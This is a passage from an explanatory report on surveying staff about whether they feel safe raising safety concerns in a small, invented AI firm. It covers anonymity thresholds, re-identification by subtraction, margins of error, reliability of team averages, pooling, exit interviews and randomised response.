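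Effectory, another survey company, requires at least five hidden respondents at a given level, according to its *Confidentiality and the number of respondents*. It makes an exception if two or more teams at that level have enough replies for their scores to be shown, because it says this makes a hidden score harder to infer. The score is harder to infer only for readers who don't know how many people replied in each team. In the invented firm, the subtraction is still exact even though five teams' scores are shown.

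The table below applies several rules to the same 42 replies. It includes the FAA's safety survey, whose contractor required groups of eight.

| Rule | Fewest replies for a group to appear | Teams that managers would see |
|---|---|---|
| US federal survey, demographic groups (2024) | 4 | All six |
| Microsoft's and Effectory's standard settings | 5 | Five, with the sixth recoverable |
| FAA safety survey | 8 | Three |
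| NHS Staff Survey | 10 | None |
| Partnership for Public Service | 30 | None |

The FAA's minimum works fairly well here. It hides the results for training, security and evaluation, which had 17 replies combined, and subtraction reveals only that nine of the 17 feel safe. But if a manager later gets a combined result for training and security, subtracting those 13 replies from the 17 reveals the result for evaluation's four. The firm should therefore fix its groups before the survey and refuse later requests for new ones. NHS organisations similarly cannot change their groups once the survey has closed and the contractor has submitted the data, and the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre tells them not to try to reconstruct hidden results.

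### How much 42 answers can show

In the whole firm, 27 of 42 respondents, or 64%, feel safe raising a concern. If chance decided who replied, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × (*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Here *p* is 0.64, *n* is the number of respondents (42) and *N* is the number of staff (60), which gives a margin of about 8 percentage points. The last part of the formula, the finite-population correction, adjusts for the survey having reached most of the firm. Without it, the margin would be over 14 points.

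But the staff who replied were not a random sample. Some of the 18 who did not reply may have been on holiday, and others may have been afraid. The true share who feel safe could be anywhere from 45% (27 of 60), if none of the 18 feels safe, to 75% (45 of 60), if all of them do. The survey cannot narrow that range. The 8-point margin would suggest that a majority of staff feel safe, but under the wider range it is possible that most do not.

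The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the staff did not reply, so a company of 3,000 with the same response rate would have an equally wide range. A response rate of 70% is quite good. The 2025 NHS survey reached 49%, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), and the 2024 US federal survey reached 41.7%.

Large surveys partly correct for missing replies by weighting. If young staff reply less often than older staff, each young respondent counts for more. Before weighting, OPM combined groups of similar staff until each had at least 30 respondents. The firm of 60 has only 42 respondents, so it could not form two such groups. Weighting also fails if frightened and confident people of the same age, sex and grade reply at different rates, which is the main worry in a survey about speaking up.

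The firm would gain more by persuading people to answer. If 54 of its 60 staff replied and 35 felt safe, the share of all staff who felt safe would be between 58% and 68%. The 12 extra replies would have narrowed the range from 30 points to 10. An outside host could send the reminders, since a personal reminder from a manager shows that the manager knows who has not replied.

Small changes from year to year mean little at this size. If 31 of 42 respondents feel safe next year, only four more than this year, the share rises from 64% to 74%. Even if the respondents in both years were random samples of staff, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points.

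### Comparing teams

A team's average can differ from another's because the teams have different climates or merely because of who is on them. Researchers estimate how far they can trust such differences from the number of respondents per team, *k*, and ICC(1), the share of the variation in individual answers that is due to the team:

reliability of a team average = *k* × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC(1))

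With an ICC(1) of 0.10, the average score of a team with eight respondents has a reliability of 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or 0.47, so more than half of the variation among such averages would be noise. The evaluation team's average, based on four replies, has a reliability of only 0.31. Reaching 0.70, a common minimum, would require 21 respondents, but no team in the firm has more than ten members.

If teams differ more, fewer respondents are needed. With an ICC(1) of 0.29, as in the earlier example of three invented teams, seven respondents give a reliability of 0.74. The firm can't easily find out which ICC(1) applies to it, because an estimate from six small teams is very imprecise. The firm should not rank its teams on these averages or tie a manager's bonus to them.

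An extreme result can still be informative. If the 15 respondents who do not feel safe were scattered among the teams by chance, the probability that all four of the evaluation team's respondents would be among them is about 1%. Such a coincidence is more likely to occur in at least one of the six teams, but the result would still be a good reason to talk to the evaluators. An outside host who told the managers about it, however, would expose the four. The host could avoid this by agreeing in advance that every team will be interviewed, whatever the answers are.

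### Why the firm cannot validate its own questionnaire

A firm that writes its own questions has to test whether they measure what it intends. The guidelines that researchers followed for the Korean hospital questionnaire set a minimum of 200 respondents, more than three times the firm's staff. Factor analysis needs a large sample because it groups items by their correlations, which small samples estimate imprecisely. With 42 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.11 to 0.63. An 11-item questionnaire has 55 such correlations, and many of the apparent groups of items would be due to chance.

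A second problem is that a measure of climate should distinguish workplaces where people speak up from those where they do not, and testing this requires many workplaces. More staff would not solve this, because one firm is a single case, or six very small ones if its teams differ.

The firm could borrow a questionnaire that others have tested, as most small workplaces do. Sorra and colleagues report that the designers of the medical office survey interviewed more than two dozen experts and office staff before testing their draft. The test had 4,174 respondents in 182 offices, according to an AHRQ presentation. Sorra and colleagues recommend using all the items in their original wording and order.

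An AI developer cannot follow that advice completely, since it has no patients. If it changes the items, it has to assume that the new ones measure the same thing, that its staff interpret them as hospital staff did, and that they still belong in the same groups. Niederhauser and Schwappach had to check these points when they moved a questionnaire from acute hospitals to rehabilitation clinics, a much smaller change. They had to combine five clinics to reach 471 respondents, because no clinic supplied more than 123. Only 24 respondents were doctors, so the study provides little evidence of how well the questions work for senior specialists, who might make up most of an AI laboratory.

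A small firm can at least check whether its staff understand the questions, though this would not show that the answers can be combined into a meaningful score.

### Remedies that keep the questionnaire

The firm could ask fewer questions. A short scale measures each individual less precisely, but much of that error cancels out in an average. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a seven-point scale. If the scale has a reliability of 0.67, measurement error adds an uncertainty of about 0.11 points to the average of 42 people. With a longer scale and a reliability of 0.88, it adds about 0.06. This difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the 18 people who did not reply, some of whom might answer a shorter questionnaire.

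The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) lists four items on raising concerns, which form a ready-made short set. Two are about whether staff feel secure or safe in speaking up, and two are about whether they are confident that the organisation would address the concern. The set covers both fear of speaking up and doubt that it would achieve anything. The firm would need to replace "unsafe clinical practice" in one item, perhaps with "an unsafe model or test".

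Dropping the questions about grade, sex and length of service would protect people more than shortening the scale would. The firm could also report only one result for all 60 staff, which gives the best protection but completely hides the evaluation team's result. As a compromise, it could fix two groups in advance. Training, security and evaluation could form a technical group, in which nine of 17 respondents (53%) feel safe, compared with 18 of 25 (72%) in the rest of the firm. Managers would see which group to look into without learning how the four evaluators answered. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so managers should treat it only as a reason to ask questions.

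An outside host can keep the raw answers away from managers. NHS organisations must use a contractor and are not allowed to receive data on individual respondents. Microsoft says that its tool keeps individuals' scores in a restricted file that administrators can view. If a firm of 60 makes one of its own staff the administrator, that person can see their colleagues' scores. Even with an outside host, managers who receive too detailed a table may be able to work out a small group's answers by subtracting other groups' results from the total.

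The host also makes it safer to give each person an individual link. The *Employee Survey Playbook* (July 2026), a guide for agencies from the US government's personnel office (OPM), compares individual links with fully anonymous surveys. Anonymous surveys may encourage candour, but people can answer more than once, and the organisation cannot send reminders only to those who have not replied. Duplicates matter in a small firm, where three extra negative answers from one person would lower the result from 64% to 60%. Individual links prevent duplicates but require staff to trust whoever holds the list. According to OPM, unclear information about who will see the answers is one of the most common causes of low participation.

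Small incentives can damage that trust. The NHS guidance warns that a prize draw for people who complete the survey may suggest that the employer can see who answered. It recommends rewards for whole groups, such as a free drink for everyone.

### Pooling and repeating surveys

Several small firms could run the same survey through one host. Ten firms with 42 respondents each would supply 420, enough to test a scale. If each firm had about four evaluators, the host could also publish a combined result for all 40 or so without exposing any one team's answers. This may be the only safe way for evaluators in such small teams to have their answers counted as a separate group.

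Pooling could also hide one terrible firm behind a good average for ten. People in the same firm tend to give similar answers, so 420 answers from ten firms give less information about the industry than 420 answers from unrelated people would. If 10% of the variation is between firms, the 420 answers are equivalent to about 82 independent ones (420 ÷ (1 + 41 × 0.10)). There may not be ten comparable laboratories willing to take part, and competitors might worry about what a host could learn about them. AIWI already pools answers from six large developers, but only their staff may take part, which excludes employees of a 60-person laboratory.

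Firms that pool their results must also use the same method. In 2024 one central survey collected answers from 674,207 US federal employees. In July 2026 OPM told agencies to run their own surveys, and *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (Wagner, 2026) reported in November that the central survey had ended. Agencies must still ask ten common questions, including one about reporting violations without fear of reprisal, but each can choose whether to survey everyone or a sample and whether responses are anonymous. A commentary, *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (Federal News Network, 2026), argued that these choices would make the results impossible to compare. Large differences may still be meaningful, but if two agencies score 60% and 65% using different methods, the gap is little evidence of which is better.

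A firm can also survey its staff more often, which would show sooner whether a dismissal had frightened people. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, called surveying once a year "sub-optimal", according to MeriTalk. Repeating a survey reduces the effect of someone answering on a bad day, but four surveys of the same 42 people do not produce 168 independent answers, and the views of the 18 who never reply are still missing.

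Repeating a survey can also reveal one person's answer by subtraction. Suppose seven members of a team average 5.0 out of 7 in March. One leaves, and the remaining six average 5.5 in June. If those six gave the same answers both times, the person who left must have answered 2 (7 × 5.0 − 6 × 5.5). The firm could prevent this by publishing results only for large groups and waiting until several people have joined or left before publishing again.

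Changing the method also makes scores from different years hard to compare. The Partnership's engagement score for civilian staff of the US Army was 70.3 in 2024, based on the government's survey, and 48.1 in 2025, based on the Partnership's own. Military Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026) reported both figures and the Partnership's warning against comparing the two surveys directly. The 22-point drop probably reflects some real decline, especially after a year of large job cuts, but nobody can say how much. A small firm that changes survey hosts or rewrites its questions every year would never have a usable trend.

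### Interviews with staff and leavers

Interviews suit small firms well because an outside interviewer can speak to everyone. In a firm of sixty people, one-hour interviews would take one person a few weeks. Interviewing everyone would eliminate sampling error, although people could still refuse to take part or hold back.

The interviewer's report is harder to keep anonymous, because leaving out every identifying detail can make the findings too vague to use. The interviewer could report a recommendation, such as "someone outside the release team should approve any shortened test", without the evidence for it. The engineer could also read the draft and then decide whether to let the interviewer describe the incident.

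Exit interviews reach people whom a staff survey misses. A firm of 60 that loses 15% of its staff each year has nine leavers to interview. The Partnership for Public Service excluded recent leavers from its 2025 survey to keep it similar to earlier federal surveys, according to its *Answering your questions about our new Public Service Viewpoint Survey*. The Partnership's chief executive, Max Stier, told Military Times that the people who had left were probably even more demoralised than those who had stayed.

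People who have left a firm no longer depend on their manager for promotion, but they may need a reference or hold equity in the firm. They may also be angry for reasons unrelated to safety. An outside interviewer who calls six months after they leave will probably get franker and calmer answers than a manager would on their last day. Nine such interviews are too few for statistics, but if three of the people interviewed came from the evaluation team and describe similar events, the firm should investigate without waiting for a larger sample.

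### Why randomised response fails here

Randomised response is a technique for asking sensitive questions without learning any individual's true answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the original design in 1965. In the firm's case, each person would privately use a random device, such as a spinner, that selects one of two statements:

- "I have withheld a safety concern this year", with probability *p*.
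- "I have not withheld a safety concern this year", with probability 1 − *p*.

The person answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up. Since the host knows *p*, it can estimate the share of staff who have withheld a concern:

estimated share = (share answering "true" − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 20% of staff have withheld a concern, then on average 35% will answer "true" (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%). From that 35%, the formula recovers the original 20% as (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5.

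The device adds noise to the estimate. With 42 direct and honest answers, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 42), or about 6 points. With randomised response, it is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 42) ÷ 0.5, or about 15 points. The 95% interval then runs from below zero to almost 50%, so the firm could not tell whether silence was rare or affected half its staff. If only nine people happened to answer "true", the estimate would be −7%.

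These figures leave out the finite-population correction, which would widen the gap. The correction reduces the direct survey's error to about 3 points but randomised response's error only to about 14, because surveying most of the firm does not remove the randomness of the spinner. Even if all 60 people took part, randomised response would have a standard error of 11 points. Without the correction, randomised response would need about 239 respondents to match the precision of 42 direct answers.

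The protection is also incomplete. In this example, 43% of the people who answer "true" have really withheld a concern, compared with 20% of all staff, so a "true" still casts some suspicion on the person who gave it. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 would protect people better but add more noise. A large company might accept this trade-off if direct questions produced many false answers. In the firm of 60, randomised response would do better than a direct survey only if staff answered the direct survey very dishonestly.

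### Evidence from small workplaces

US medical offices provide the most relevant evidence on workplaces of roughly this size. A database described by AHRQ covers 27,103 respondents from 935 offices who completed the medical office survey between November 2011 and November 2013, an average of 29 per office. Sorra and colleagues cite later response rates of 68% for offices that surveyed staff online and 78% for those that used paper. If similar rates applied to the earlier surveys, the average office had roughly 40 staff.

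These figures show that questionnaires are practical in small workplaces and that response rates there can be well above those of the NHS or the US government. They also suggest that the invented firm's 70% is realistic. But the offices chose to contribute their results, and those that struggled to get replies may have chosen not to. A high response rate also doesn't show that people answered honestly.

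The evidence is weaker for the smallest workplaces. AHRQ acknowledged in its presentation on the pilot test that few very small practices had taken part. The recommended minimum of five staff is therefore better understood as a sensible precaution than as proof that the survey works at that size.

Thousands of medical offices do similar work, so a small office can compare itself with hundreds of others even though its own result is imprecise. A 60-person AI laboratory has very few counterparts. Its staff may have worked with people at most of them, which makes an industry-wide survey easier to organise but harder to keep anonymous.

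### Choosing by size

The table assumes that the response rate is 70%, that 64% of respondents feel safe, and that ICC(1) is 0.10. The first four columns are arithmetic and the last is a judgement.

| Staff | Replies | Margin if chance decides who replies | Most groups with 21 replies each | What probably suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 14 points | None | Outside interviews with everyone, and no scored survey |
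| 60 | 42 | 8 points | 2 | About four questions through an outside host, plus interviews with every evaluator and leaver |
| 300 | 210 | 4 points | 10 | A reworded existing scale, results for up to ten groups, and interviews with safety staff |
| 3,000 | 2,100 | 1 point | 100 | A full survey that the company validates itself, checked against interviews and case records |

In a firm of 20, a survey score would add little to what an interviewer could learn in a week, and staff would have good reason to doubt that the survey was anonymous. They could still discuss the survey questions together, as Sorra and colleagues suggest for small offices, unless they are afraid to contradict the founder. In that case, an outside interviewer is the better choice.

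The recommendation for 60 staff is the most debatable. The case for using a questionnaire is that a few people will admit on a form what they would not tell an interviewer, and four questions take almost no time to answer. Some managers would still skip it and interview everyone. A minimum of ten replies per group seems wiser than five, since specialists know one another's work and can often guess who wrote what.

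A firm of 300 people with 210 replies just meets the guideline of 200 for testing a scale, but would miss it if the response rate fell to 60%. It would do better to pool its data with a few similar firms. Its ten groups also need not match its organisation chart. Combining evaluators from several departments into one group of 30 would be more useful than reporting results for three departments in which their answers are mixed with those of other staff.

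A small team in a large company needs much the same approach as a small firm. If eight people at a company of 3,000 run the tests before each release, the company has to arrange for someone outside their chain of command to talk to each of them.
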